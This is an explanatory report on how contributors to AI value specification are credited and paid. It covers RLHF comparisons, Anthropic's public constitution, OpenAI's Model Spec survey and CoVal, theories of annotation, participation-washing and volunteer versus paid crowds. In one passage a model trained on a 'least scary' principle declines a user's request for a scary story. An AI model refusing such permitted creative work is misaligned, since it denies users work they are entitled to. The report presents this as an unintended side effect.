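# Credit and incentives for people who help specify AI values

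## What do people contribute to an AI's values, and what do they get for it?

Value specification is the work of stating how an AI system should behave when values are at stake, such as when a user wants help with a campaign speech or asks a question on which reasonable people disagree. People can do this by writing rules, giving examples of good answers, or judging that one answer is better than another. Much of the work happens inside the companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but those companies also take in material from outsiders. Anyone who supplies a rule, vote, comparison, rating or comment for this work is a contributor, whether or not they are paid.

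Some contributors earn an hourly wage, while others get a random ID number and the possibility that a company might change a sentence in response to their input. These rewards can alter what goes into a model, which affects its users, who far outnumber the people who helped shape it.

Researchers have run few direct experiments on this question. Most of the relevant evidence comes from theory and from comparable crowd systems, especially Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add context to posts. Anthropic and OpenAI have documented their own public-input projects, which provide direct evidence of what developers do with contributions but only weak evidence about rewards, because neither company reports varying what contributors received.

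### How a comparison trains a model

Suppose a user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and a model writes two answers. One argues for the policy, and the other gives the arguments for and against it. A contributor reads both and picks the balanced one.

That pick is a comparison, the raw material of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people preferred. The developer collects many comparisons and uses them to train a separate model, the reward model or preference model, which gives any answer a score. As Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, point out, many versions of RLHF rest on ideas such as the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula that links scores to paired choices:

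P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 70 of 100 contributors pick the balanced answer, the best-fitting gap between the scores is about 0.85; if 90 do, the gap is about 2.2. The developer then has the chatbot write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

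Each person's pick changed the scores only very slightly, and by that point nobody could recover it from the finished model. The 30 people who preferred the one-sided answer narrowed the gap between the two scores, but the balanced answer still scores higher, so training still pushes the model towards it.

### How a proposed rule enters a constitution

A rule is easier to trace to the people who contributed it. An AI constitution is a written set of principles that developers use to train or guide a model; OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, defines one minimally as a description of a system's intended values and behaviour. Carlsmith helped write the current constitution for Anthropic's Claude, though he was speaking only for himself. A developer can give a model such a document as instructions, but he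 thinks its more important use is in creating and grading training data.

Members of the public wrote most of the raw material for one experimental constitution. Anthropic published the results in 2023, after running the exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a San Francisco organisation. A survey company, PureSpectrum, recruited 1,002 US adults as a representative sample by age, gender, income and geography. The organisers admitted only people who had recently both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without that filter had produced confused and off-topic statements. Participants worked on Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. (Huang and colleagues give the average as 34 votes per person; those totals divide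 to 38.)

Three of the statements asked for an AI that would be accessible to, adaptable to, or understanding of people with disabilities. The organisers had written 21 seed statements to show participants what a usable rule looked like, and none of them mentioned disability. So the idea came from participants, and it can be traced from start to finish.

A contributed statement first had to pass moderation. According to *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account of the project, the Collective Intelligence Project moderated the statements alone, using criteria it had agreed with Anthropic in advance. It removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and demands that a constitution could not meet, such as that the AI report illegal activity, which left 275 statements. Anthropic concedes that reasonable people could disagree with some of these decisions.

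Polis sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated probabilities of agreement in the two groups. This is a bridging aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many contributions into one result that favours statements approved by people who usually disagree. A statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72, just below the project's effective cut-off of 0.723. The researchers set this cut-off themselves. They took the top-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, because Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 and they wanted to lower the risk that training would fail.

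Researchers from both organisations then merged overlapping statements and reworded the results as instructions. The three disability statements became number 14 of 75 principles, an instruction for the grader to prefer the response "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities". After merging, an idea submitted ten times had no more weight than if one person had submitted it. Anthropic acknowledges that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and says it is unsure that it struck the right balance.

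In training, a grader model chose which of two responses to a prompt was more consistent with a principle. Those choices and human comparisons about helpfulness were used to train the same preference model, so the weight the developer gave to each mattered a great deal. Early versions of Anthropic's model answered the prompt "hey" with an apology for their previous harmful responses because the training mix contained too much harmlessness data. The team fixed the problem by reducing that data's weight, and contributors had no vote in the decision.

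Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one written by Anthropic. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of BBQ, a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out information. The difference was especially large for disability. Huang and colleagues think the accessibility principle may explain that, which is plausible, but they did not test the principle by itself. Another public principle favoured the response that was "least scary". When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the public model declined and the other model wrote one. The person who proposed that principle probably did not mean it to rule out scary stories that users ask for.

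### What OpenAI asked of its contributors

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. It followed pilot studies with around 1,000 people, which OpenAI mentions in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*. All the participants in the survey could read English, though they could write their reasons in their native language. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, ranked four candidate answers to each, explained the ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good response. They did not have to propose rules or read the Model Spec.

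OpenAI then had to infer rules from rankings. It built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that ranked the same answers by applying the existing document, and found that people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI used two methods to turn them into proposed changes to the document. In one, a model proposed amendments and tested whether they made the ranker agree more with participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted proposals, and a model checked these against the reasons participants wrote. The researcher did better on at least one subtle case, inferring that participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent.

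Internal reviewers made the final decisions. They weighed the crowd's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that a survey about single answers could not reveal. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants, and acknowledges that it may have misinterpreted their views.

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the announcement, lists what happened to three of the proposals, and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) gives the same outcomes:

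- **Adopted:** a clarification on political content. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content". The new one allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the politician or party, and keeps the ban on exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. OwnYourAI describes this as one of the adopted changes, so there may be others.
- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it and OpenAI had already meant to allow it, but the company wanted more research and product work on safeguards.
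- **Rejected:** more tailored political content. Many participants favoured it. OpenAI judged the risk of individualised political targeting at scale to be too great.

Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the only change OpenAI adopted was the one that best fit existing policy. OpenAI also warns that it is less likely to adopt changes that would apply at higher levels of the Spec's hierarchy of instructions.

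OpenAI released a dataset from the same study in January 2026. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the criteria rather than the rankings. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. Language-model classifiers then removed unusable entries, leaving 986 prompts and around 15,000 criteria.

The dataset has two versions, which treat views held by a minority of contributors differently. CoVal-full keeps conflicting criteria. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include the relevant Islamic context. CoVal-core includes neither, because it keeps at most four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt, which OpenAI selected with a language model and human review. Hitzig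 and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives in their contributor pool.

The scoring rule for CoVal-full also determines how much influence each person has. A criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Participants never saw one another's written-in criteria, so each of those was rated only by the person who wrote it. A written-in criterion that its writer rated 10 therefore has a weight of 10, while a ready-made criterion that 16 people rated 4 on average has a weight of 8.

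In a follow-up study with new answers, raters preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score a little over 60% of the time, a modest but real improvement over the 50% expected by chance. OpenAI offers the dataset as a tool for measuring and debating how models behave, and stresses that the criteria represent the participants, not the company. CoVal contributors have therefore helped build a measurement tool rather than write rules for models.

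### Public input in 2026

Apart from CoVal, the companies' 2026 publications mostly describe documents that employees write and outsiders comment on. In January, Anthropic announced that it would train Claude on an 84-page constitution intended to instil "good judgment" and "ethical character" (Sibarium, 2026, *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*). Carlsmith argues that publishing such a document lets the public see and respond to what a company is trying to do.

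OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the company's own procedure. Any employee can comment or propose a change, a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final updates, and dozens of people have contributed text. The company attributes many changes since the first version to public feedback, which it gets through forms, published criticism and organised exercises like the 2025 survey.

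Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes the year's largest group of respondents, 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries whom the company asked what they wanted from AI. The foreword uses their answers to illustrate AI's benefits, with users describing more time to cook with a parent or read *Hamlet*. What people want from AI is a broader question than how it should behave when values conflict, and answers to the first are hard to turn into rules for the second.

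### Four kinds of reward

Contributors to projects like these can receive money, recognition, standing within the system, or influence on the result.

Money is the easiest reward to describe, but even here the record is patchy. In the Anthropic project, the raters who compared the finished models earned at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time, through a platform called Surge AI. Huang and colleagues do not state what the 1,002 people who supplied and voted on the rules received, and OpenAI's announcement gives no rate for its survey either. Survey panels commonly pay participants, so these people were probably paid something. That would not settle whether the payment was for labour, information or a say in the AI's values.

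Recognition went almost entirely to the researchers. An appendix to the Huang paper lists the people who led the project, trained the models and ran the political evaluation. The organisers reasonably chose not to collect participants' names, to protect their privacy. Participants were identified by random IDs, so no one can credit the person who wrote the disability rule.

Standing is a position in the system that a contributor earns by contributing. The Anthropic project had a basic version of this, in which participants had to vote on 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before they could add one. Community Notes goes much further, keeping running scores that affect what a contributor may do.

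Contributors have influence when what they say changes the result. The disability rule is the clearest example. Influence is an unreliable reward because it depends on other people's votes and on staff decisions, and it can work as an incentive only if contributors expect it or can see it. Anthropic published the public constitution, so participants could look for familiar ideas in it, but a person whose comparison trained a reward model has no similar document to check.

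### Who contributes, and what they say

A reward can change who contributes, and it can change what a given person says. Suppose 60 of 100 unpaid contributors back a strict rule on medical advice, but only 45 of the next 100 do after the organisers start paying $20 each. The money may have drawn in people who care less about medical advice, or the same sort of people may have told the organisers what they thought a paying client wanted to hear. The totals would be the same in either case. If the crowd has changed, the organisers can recruit differently or reweight the answers, but reweighting doesn't help if people have stopped reporting what they think.

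Huang and colleagues found that requiring Polis participants to vote on 30 statements before adding their own helped to reduce duplicate and nonsense statements. Careless participants may have given up before they reached the box for new statements. Those who reached it may also have written better statements because they had already read 30 examples. It is hard to tell these two effects apart in practice.

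An experiment could separate the effect of rewards on what people say from their effect on who turns up. To measure the first, organisers would recruit everyone with the same offer, then raise the reward for a randomly chosen half before anyone answers. To measure the second, they would advertise a lower reward to some people and a higher one to others, then, once everyone had signed up, tell them all that they would receive the higher one.

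## Are contributors rewarded for labour, for information or for a say?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to tidy up the prose in a letter to the local newspaper, and the letter includes the sentence "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems." *Nothing Comes Without Its World* (Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, 2024) uses that sentence to show how much ideas of hate speech differ, since some people see scapegoating and others see a frustrated political opinion. The chatbot writes two answers. The first corrects the whole letter, and the second corrects everything except that sentence and explains why it declined to edit it. Of ten contributors who compare the answers, seven prefer the second and three prefer the first.

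The three dissenters' contribution depends on why the developer asked them. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026), a philosopher, distinguishes three roles for contributors. They may extend the developer's own judgment to cases its staff have no time for, supply evidence about something the developer doesn't know, or exercise some authority as members of the public. Coyne works out how each role affects the way a developer chooses and instructs contributors, and checks and combines their answers. He does not discuss pay, so the conclusions about money below are inferences from his models.

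### One prompt, three models

In extension, the developer has already decided that its chatbot should not polish sentences that blame a whole group of people, and the contributors' job is to apply that decision. The three dissenters got it wrong, and the developer has no reason to keep their answers. OpenAI worked roughly this way on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room, and favoured applicants who agreed with them. A developer can check contributors' answers against its own and use a majority vote to remove random errors. It can pay a wage, and a bonus for matching the official answer is also reasonable, because matching it is the job. This cheats nobody, provided the developer doesn't present the result as the public's values.

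Under the evidence model, the developer is trying to learn something, and Coyne separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks. Suppose the letter also includes the claim that crime in the town has doubled. The claim is either true or false, so it makes sense to pay more for people who can read police statistics and to reward correct answers. A majority vote also helps. If each contributor is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 78% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 92%.

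Whether people in the town find the sentence about immigrants offensive is a different sort of question, because the three dissenters' answers are part of what the developer wants to measure. Its best estimate from them is that 30% of people would want the sentence edited, and recording only the majority's choice would discard that estimate. With ten randomly chosen people the estimate is rough (a standard error of about 14 percentage points), but with 1,000 the error falls to about 1.4 points. The developer is paying for honest answers from enough of the right people. It has no answer key to check those answers against, and low agreement among contributors may only mean that the town disagrees. It should therefore pay the three the same as the seven, though it might offer more to people from groups it struggles to reach, since their answers add more information.

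Coyne finds something close to the evidence model in Anthropic's early work on RLHF. The researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They banned a few people who supplied very poor data but did not filter workers by agreement.

Under the authority model, the three have cast votes and lost. Their votes count because of who they are, whether or not they are right. Coyne thinks a lone contributor has no such standing, but a random or representative group might if the developer agrees to be bound by its vote. The group would then be something like a "mini-legislature". One objection is that the voters can hardly have authority over the developer when it writes the questions and pays them. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then keep them at arm's length. That comparison works in principle, but only if the developer is not free to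 ignore the vote.

Pay for voters should be equal, and high enough that poorer people can afford to take part. Checks can cover whether someone is eligible, paying attention and voting only once, but not how they vote. Under majority rule, the three still get nothing they wanted on this prompt. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept such a defeat when they vote on many issues and can expect to win some. That reason is much weaker if the same three people lose every vote about immigration.

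Coyne also classifies "jury learning" as a form of authority. This 2022 system models each person who labelled a dataset and lets its operator choose which groups decide, and in what proportions. It can give a minority group much more weight than a simple majority vote would. However, the operator picks the jurors, and they never vote on the new case themselves, so it is a rather weak form of authority.

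Coyne recommends the evidence model for questions about offensiveness, the authority model for political controversy, and the extension model, perhaps with some evidence about customers' tastes, for style. The letter raises all three kinds of question: whether the sentence is offensive, whether a chatbot should help people publish it, and what tone to take when declining. He would collect answers to each separately. This costs more, but contributors would at least know what they were being paid to do. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked people to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which leaves open whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. With instructions like those, the three dissenters and the seven others may have been answering different questions.

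Coyne thinks Anthropic's public constitution is probably a mixture of authority and evidence. He considers this coherent, since people can respect a jury both because it tends to get things right and because its members were randomly chosen. The project's details fit evidence better, because its entry filter made participants better informed but less representative, and the researchers set the cut-off. OpenAI's 2025 survey was also evidence, since OpenAI's staff were free to reject what participants favoured.

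### What contributors are owed

People who argue for a fair wage see contributors as workers whom the industry hides. *Global Inequalities in the Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of data workers in four countries, argues that hiding these workers reinforces a wider shift of power and resources from labour to capital. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), which describes a series of annotation workshops, calls the work intellectual, emotional and embodied labour. The organisers did not pay participants for the introductory workshop because they considered it a first meeting with people who might join a longer project. When they did pay, participants were grateful and sometimes surprised, and compared the arrangement with other projects they had known. The organisers add that unhappy participants may have kept quiet.

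There is less agreement on what makes a wage fair. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026) reports paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $7.50 an hour, which it notes is above the US federal minimum wage. That is less than half the $15.50 that raters earned in Anthropic's project. Workers needed at least 500 approved tasks, an approval rate above 90%, and a score of at least 90 on an English test. The researchers describe the work as objective labelling that collects no opinions, and a wage seems to be enough reward for that sort of job. It is less clear that $7.50 an hour is enough when people are asked to judge what a chatbot should do with a letter about immigrants.

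Supporters of "data as labour" want contributors to receive a continuing share of what their data earns. In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) object that technology companies treat users' data as free, which weakens the incentive to produce good data and distributes the gains unequally. In a commentary on that paper, also titled *Should we treat data as labor?*, Lanier and Weyl blame monopsony, a market with so few buyers that they can hold the price down. Lanier and Weyl propose "data labor unions" that could bargain, call strikes and certify the quality of data, and they want regulators to consider a minimum data wage.

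The wider idea is data dignity, which *Community by Design* (2025) defines as fair compensation, recognition and decent working conditions. In The New Yorker's *There Is No A.I.* (2023), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier imagines someone asking an AI for an animated film of their children among talking cats in an oil-painted world. A data-dignity system would identify the painters, cat portraitists and voice actors who mattered most to the result, then acknowledge and perhaps pay them. Lanier admits that supporters disagree about how detailed the accounting should be. He was still making the case three years later, according to *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration* (Boran, 2026).

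Comparisons fit the word "labour" better than most of the data these writers have in mind, because people make them deliberately and for someone else's purposes. Royalties suit them less well, because removing one of the ten contributors from a large training set would hardly change the model. That contributor's computed share would be tiny and a threat to withdraw would give them no leverage, which is a good argument for bargaining as a group. Royalties also give contributors a stake in sales. If customers like a chatbot that edits whatever they paste in, a contributor on a royalty has a financial reason to choose an answer that does so, whatever they think of the sentence.

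*Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) objects to selling personal data. It accepts that users have too little bargaining power, but warns that treating data as labour can turn protections people ought to keep into property they can sell, and that those who most need cash will feel the most pressure to sell. It mentions data dividends and public data trusts as other ways to return part of the profits to the community. A person's dividend does not have to depend on what they gave up.

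Jurors offer a different comparison, because they get money towards the costs of serving and the amount doesn't depend on their verdict. Under the British government's guidance, *What you can claim if you’re an employee*, jurors are not paid for jury service but can usually claim up to £64.95 a day towards lost earnings and extra care costs, £5.71 for food and drink, and their travel. US federal jurors get an attendance fee of $50 a day and 72.5 cents a mile, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Payment* page.

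Low compensation can keep people off a jury. In 2022 San Francisco began paying $100 a day, up from $15, to jurors on low and moderate incomes who would otherwise have faced financial hardship. *Be The Jury* (2023), from the San Francisco Treasurer's Financial Justice Project, found that 84% of participants said they could not have served without the money. Their median household income was $38,000, compared with $121,826 for the area. The figures come from the programme's own evaluation and from people who had taken the money, but it is plausible that someone with a household income of $38,000 can't afford a week in court at $15 a day.

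On this view, contributors are owed enough money to afford to take part, and their decision should count. The analogy with a jury is weaker on the second point. A court must act on a jury's verdict, or at least needs a legal reason not to, while a developer can read ten comparisons about the letter and do as it likes. Jurors also hear the evidence and argue with one another before deciding, whereas most contributors give their answers alone.

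Finally, some systems rely on volunteers who help build something shared. The best-known AI-adjacent example is Community Notes. In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador and former digital minister, praises it because volunteers write the notes and X displays only those that people with differing views find helpful. Tang sees this as a move towards steering power that is distributed and open to audit. On this view, volunteers are owed influence and openness, and paying them might even seem irrelevant.

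A weakness of relying on volunteers is that a company may own the platform they improve. Someone who writes a Community Note for free adds to the public record but also makes X more useful. For value specification, a reasonable test is what contributors can keep and use elsewhere. Anthropic published the public constitution and OpenAI released the CoVal data, both of which anyone can reuse, but neither release gave contributors any control over the models the companies sell.

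### Participation washing

A developer that asks 1,000 people for their views can claim afterwards that the public had a say. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call the abuse of participation "participation-washing". They distinguish participation as work, which is often unpaid or even unknowing; participation as consultation, in short projects that the organisers control; and participation as justice, in long partnerships that benefit both sides. As an example of consultation going wrong, they describe how property developers may hold the workshops a city requires for project approval but ignore what people say in them.

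The criticism draws on the history of participatory design, which large US companies took up in the 1970s and 80s to make better office technology more cheaply, according to *Power to the People?* (2022). Customers got better products, but the people consulted didn't have to benefit and were very unlikely to gain power. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) connects the criticism to Arnstein's "Ladder of Citizen Participation", a scale of how much power a process gives citizens. Paying participants more doesn't move them up that ladder, because they are still only being consulted if the company can discard their answers.

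Coyne has a more exact version of the charge, which he calls misattribution. A developer advertises evidence or authority while keeping much of the extension model. If the chatbot then edits the letter and someone objects, the company can attribute the decision to the public, although its own staff made it. Coyne suggests calling this "responsibility laundering".

Developers can fairly reply that consulting people without sharing power is misleading only if they oversell it. OpenAI was open about who made the final decisions after its survey, so a reader of the announcement could hardly think the public was in charge. Coyne also sees some value in leaving responsibility with the developer, so that someone remains answerable when a model does harm.

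Beyond candour, Sloane and colleagues want developers to seek consent, let people opt out, offer compensation, and design each consultation for its own setting. They doubt that companies can achieve participation as justice, because lasting partnerships don't scale the way products do. *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (2024) cites frameworks other researchers proposed for fairer partnerships, and studies the "brokers" who run participation inside projects and have to manage differences in power.

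Tang argues for giving contributors real power, and cites a case from Taiwan, where scammers were using AI-generated videos of celebrities. The organisers sent 200,000 random text messages, and 447 people who mirrored the population deliberated in groups of ten. Within months new laws had unanimous support in parliament, and by 2025, Tang writes, the scam adverts had gone. This is much more than most consultations achieve. But Tang was part of the government that the account praises, and fraud is easier to agree on than immigration. The proposals also needed a parliament to turn them into law, and AI companies have no equivalent body between the public and the product.

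Giving up on consultation might also be worse than doing it badly. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers and found that most never define values and rely on preferences instead. They warn that replacing human annotators with synthetic data and AI judges could close off other ways of contesting a model's values. When a developer consults people and overrules some of them, their disagreement is at least on record.

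### Does money corrupt the answer?

Paying people to state their values may be acceptable if the pay is for their time, as it is for jurors, who are paid the same whatever their verdict. Paying for content would make the amount depend on what contributors say.

Suppose the developer pays each of the ten contributors $5 for twenty minutes. The three who want the letter edited in full lose nothing by saying so. Now suppose it also pays a $1 bonus for matching its preferred answer, which is to decline. Each dissenter who knows this gives up $1 by answering honestly. If all three would rather have the dollar, the developer records a 10–0 result instead of 7–3.

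Under the extension model, this result is a success because the contributors have learned to apply the policy. But their answers are worthless as evidence about the town, and rewarding them is close to bribery if the answers count as votes. Bonuses for factual accuracy are different. A contributor who earns an extra dollar for finding the right crime figure has a reason to look it up, and someone can check the answer against police records, but no record can settle whether a chatbot ought to edit the letter.

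The jury programme does not test this argument about incentives. San Francisco's evaluation covers who could serve and does not compare verdicts under different kinds of pay. Contributors may also have fewer genuine preferences for pay to corrupt than the argument implies. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that their answers often represent no genuine preference. If so, pay for content is probably more dangerous, because a small bonus could decide an answer that the contributor had no strong reason to give either way.

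A company that means to pay for time can easily end up paying for the content of people's answers. If it pays by the hour but drops people who disagree with it, a dissenter may be risking next month's income, a much larger penalty than losing a $1 bonus. Attention checks can have the same effect. An instruction to pick the third option tests whether people are reading. But a company is paying for content if it asks, as a check, whether a sentence about immigrants is hateful and refuses to pay anyone who says no.

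## Who takes part when the work is paid, and who when it is not?

Even a flat payment, which doesn't reward any particular answer, can change the result because it affects who takes part. Unpaid projects attract people who already care about the subject or enjoy the task, while paid projects also attract people who mainly want the money. Neither group is likely to resemble the people who will use the finished model, but organisers who pay can at least choose whom to pay.

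### Volunteers

The Moral Machine was a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car should kill when it could not save everyone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018) describes it as a multilingual "serious game". According to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, about 2.3 million volunteers played out nearly 40 million scenarios. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, a later analysis, counts 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories. It used only 51,122 of them, leaving out anyone who had skipped one of the 13 dilemmas or answered more than once.

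Few research budgets could pay that many people. But the players were people who had come across the game and wanted to play it. Adding more of them gives a more precise picture of what such people think, but still leaves out everyone else. A larger sample also can't fix a badly posed question. The results suggested that people wanted cars to favour some lives over others, such as the young over the old and the rich over the poor. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that this apparent preference came from the game's trolley-style dilemmas.

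The work on OpenAssistant was closer to what AI companies do. In 2023 its volunteers wrote and rated conversations to produce a free training dataset for chatbots, and their only reward during the work was points and leaderboards. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people took part. Of the 270 who answered a survey on the project's chat server, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. Their education varied widely, and about 40% had never contributed to an open-source project before. The survey probably over-represents the most active volunteers, but they supplied much of the data.

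Although the dataset covers 35 languages, most of the messages are in English or Spanish. Kilcher and colleagues attribute the English to the project's origins in the English-speaking open-source community, and the Spanish to publicity from prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning. A few well-known enthusiasts therefore seem to have changed who contributed without paying anyone.

It is less clear how much relying on young men changed the values in the data. The guidelines told volunteers not to rank replies by their personal beliefs. This fits Coyne's extension model, in which a 26-year-old programmer and his grandmother should, in theory, produce the same ranking. But the volunteers also chose what to ask and wrote most of the replies, and they had much more freedom in those tasks. A small number of them did a large share of the work, and Kilcher and colleagues think this probably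 gave those people's values and interests too much weight.

### Paid and recruited crowds

To build PRISM, a dataset from late 2023, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*) paid 1,500 people £9 an hour to describe their values, talk to language models about subjects including controversial ones, and rate the answers. They recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. In the United States and Britain, they matched samples to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they set up separate studies for different countries, capped the number of places in each, and balanced men and women where they could.

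Kirk and colleagues also collected figures on the contributors to two early RLHF projects, both of which paid them. The table shows these figures alongside those for PRISM and OpenAssistant.

| Crowd | People who gave details | Age | Men | With a degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (unpaid) | 270 | median 26 | 89% | varied widely |
| OpenAI's InstructGPT (paid) | 19 | 74% under 35 | 47% | 89% |
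| Anthropic's early RLHF work (paid) | 28 | 46% under 35 | 54% | 71% |
| PRISM (paid, with quotas) | 1,500 | 50% under 35 | 50% | 59% |

All three paid crowds had a far more even balance of men and women than OpenAssistant, but they had little else in common. The 28 people who supplied more than 80% of Anthropic's feedback all lived in the United States, while the largest groups in OpenAI's crowd lived in the Philippines and Bangladesh. Paying people does not produce any particular mix, because so much depends on where an organiser recruits.

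PRISM is the most varied of the four, with participants born in 75 countries, and *PRISM-X* (2026) still draws on it for experiments with personalised models. But about 65% of PRISM's 1,500 participants were white, all of them spoke English, 31 were Muslim and five were Hindu. Quotas could only draw on people who had already joined Prolific. Every eligible member in Africa lived in South Africa, so no quota could have reached people living elsewhere on the continent.

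Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger, and its contributors were paid much better. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, hired 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India at $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Even with this pay, the full group was not balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, so the researchers also built a balanced subset of 2,215 people, which leaves out nearly four in ten contributors.

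### What draws each group

None of these projects offered the same task to comparable people with and without pay. The best evidence on what attracts paid and unpaid contributors comes from a similar system, Drafty, a public spreadsheet of computer science professors that anyone can edit. In spring 2023, Wallace, Massachi and colleagues paid 115 people on Prolific $8, $12 or $16 an hour to add missing professors, while 2,723 ordinary visitors used the site unpaid (*Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions*, 2025). People in both groups could also take a survey for a one-in-four chance of winning a $25 gift card, and 121 gave usable answers.

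The survey was a discrete choice experiment, a method that works out what people care about from their choices between imaginary options. Participants saw 20 pairs of tasks and picked one from each pair. The tasks differed in eight features:

- hourly pay
- length
- difficulty
- the reason for doing the task
- what it required, such as working with other people or with AI
- who asked
- what would happen to the contribution
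- how the task seemed, for example interesting, unethical or likely to help others

The researchers used the choices to estimate a score for every level of every feature, such as $12 an hour or 15 minutes. A feature mattered more if the scores of its best and worst levels were further apart.

Pay mattered most to the paid workers, 70% more than how the task seemed. The unpaid visitors cared most about how the task seemed, and pay mattered 40% less. Like the paid workers, though, they preferred $16 an hour to nothing. They were more willing than the paid workers to help when a friend asked, and liked working with other people, while the paid workers were more open to working with AI. Reputation points did not attract either group much. Both preferred to contribute anonymously and disliked tasks where they could not see or edit their contribution afterwards.

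The scores can also be turned into prices. For unpaid visitors, cutting a task from 30 minutes to 15 added 4.5 points, and cutting the pay from $12 an hour to $8 took away 3.8. The shorter task could therefore pay

(4.5 / 3.8) × $4 = $4.74

an hour less and be just as attractive. For paid workers the figure was only $3.35, because they minded the loss of pay more. Making a dull $16-an-hour task interesting was worth up to $3.23 an hour to paid workers, and up to the full $16 to unpaid visitors. Unpaid visitors would also accept an extra 20 minutes on a 15-minute task if it became interesting, and paid workers an extra 10.

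Unpaid visitors made better edits too. They were 1.9 times as accurate as paid workers on facts that were hard to find, and 1.5 times as accurate on those that needed expertise. Higher pay did not improve accuracy, which was 79% at $8 an hour, 76% at $12 and 73% at $16, a difference that could easily be chance. The most likely reason visitors did better is that they knew and cared more about the subject. They rated their interest in computer science at 4.3 on average on a five-point scale, while each group of paid workers averaged 3.0 or less.

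A small number of people who had chosen to take a survey made these choices, and the tasks were imaginary. The tasks also concerned facts, which matters a lot for value specification. Someone who volunteers to correct a list of professors probably knows more about professors than the average person, but someone who volunteers to write rules about abortion probably has a stronger view on it, not necessarily a better one.

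### How a flat fee selects people

Suppose people join a study when

fee + enjoyment > value of their time,

with all three measured in pounds per hour. An accountant values an hour at £40, a student at £6, and neither has any interest in AI. If the study pays nothing, both stay away. A campaigner whose time is also worth £40 joins anyway, because having a say on AI is worth £45 an hour to her. At £9 an hour the student joins as well. The accountant doesn't join until the fee passes £40.

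A flat fee is the same for everyone who takes part, but it is worth much more to some people than to others. Among people with little interest in the subject, it attracts those who could earn little otherwise in the same time, such as students, people between jobs and people in places where wages are low. Without a fee, the participants would mostly be people who care strongly about the subject, such as campaigners. The fee therefore lowers the share of enthusiasts, which is useful if the organisers want to know what ordinary users think.

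*Chain of Alignment* (2024), which recruited Americans through Prolific to help write guidelines for a language model, reports that its sample had a larger share of low earners and a smaller share of high earners than the US public. This fits the prediction above, though it may also reflect who joins Prolific. Meta's sliding scale should reduce the imbalance between countries and between levels of education, but it can't do much about the imbalance between busy and idle people in the same pay band.

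### What quotas and reweighting can repair

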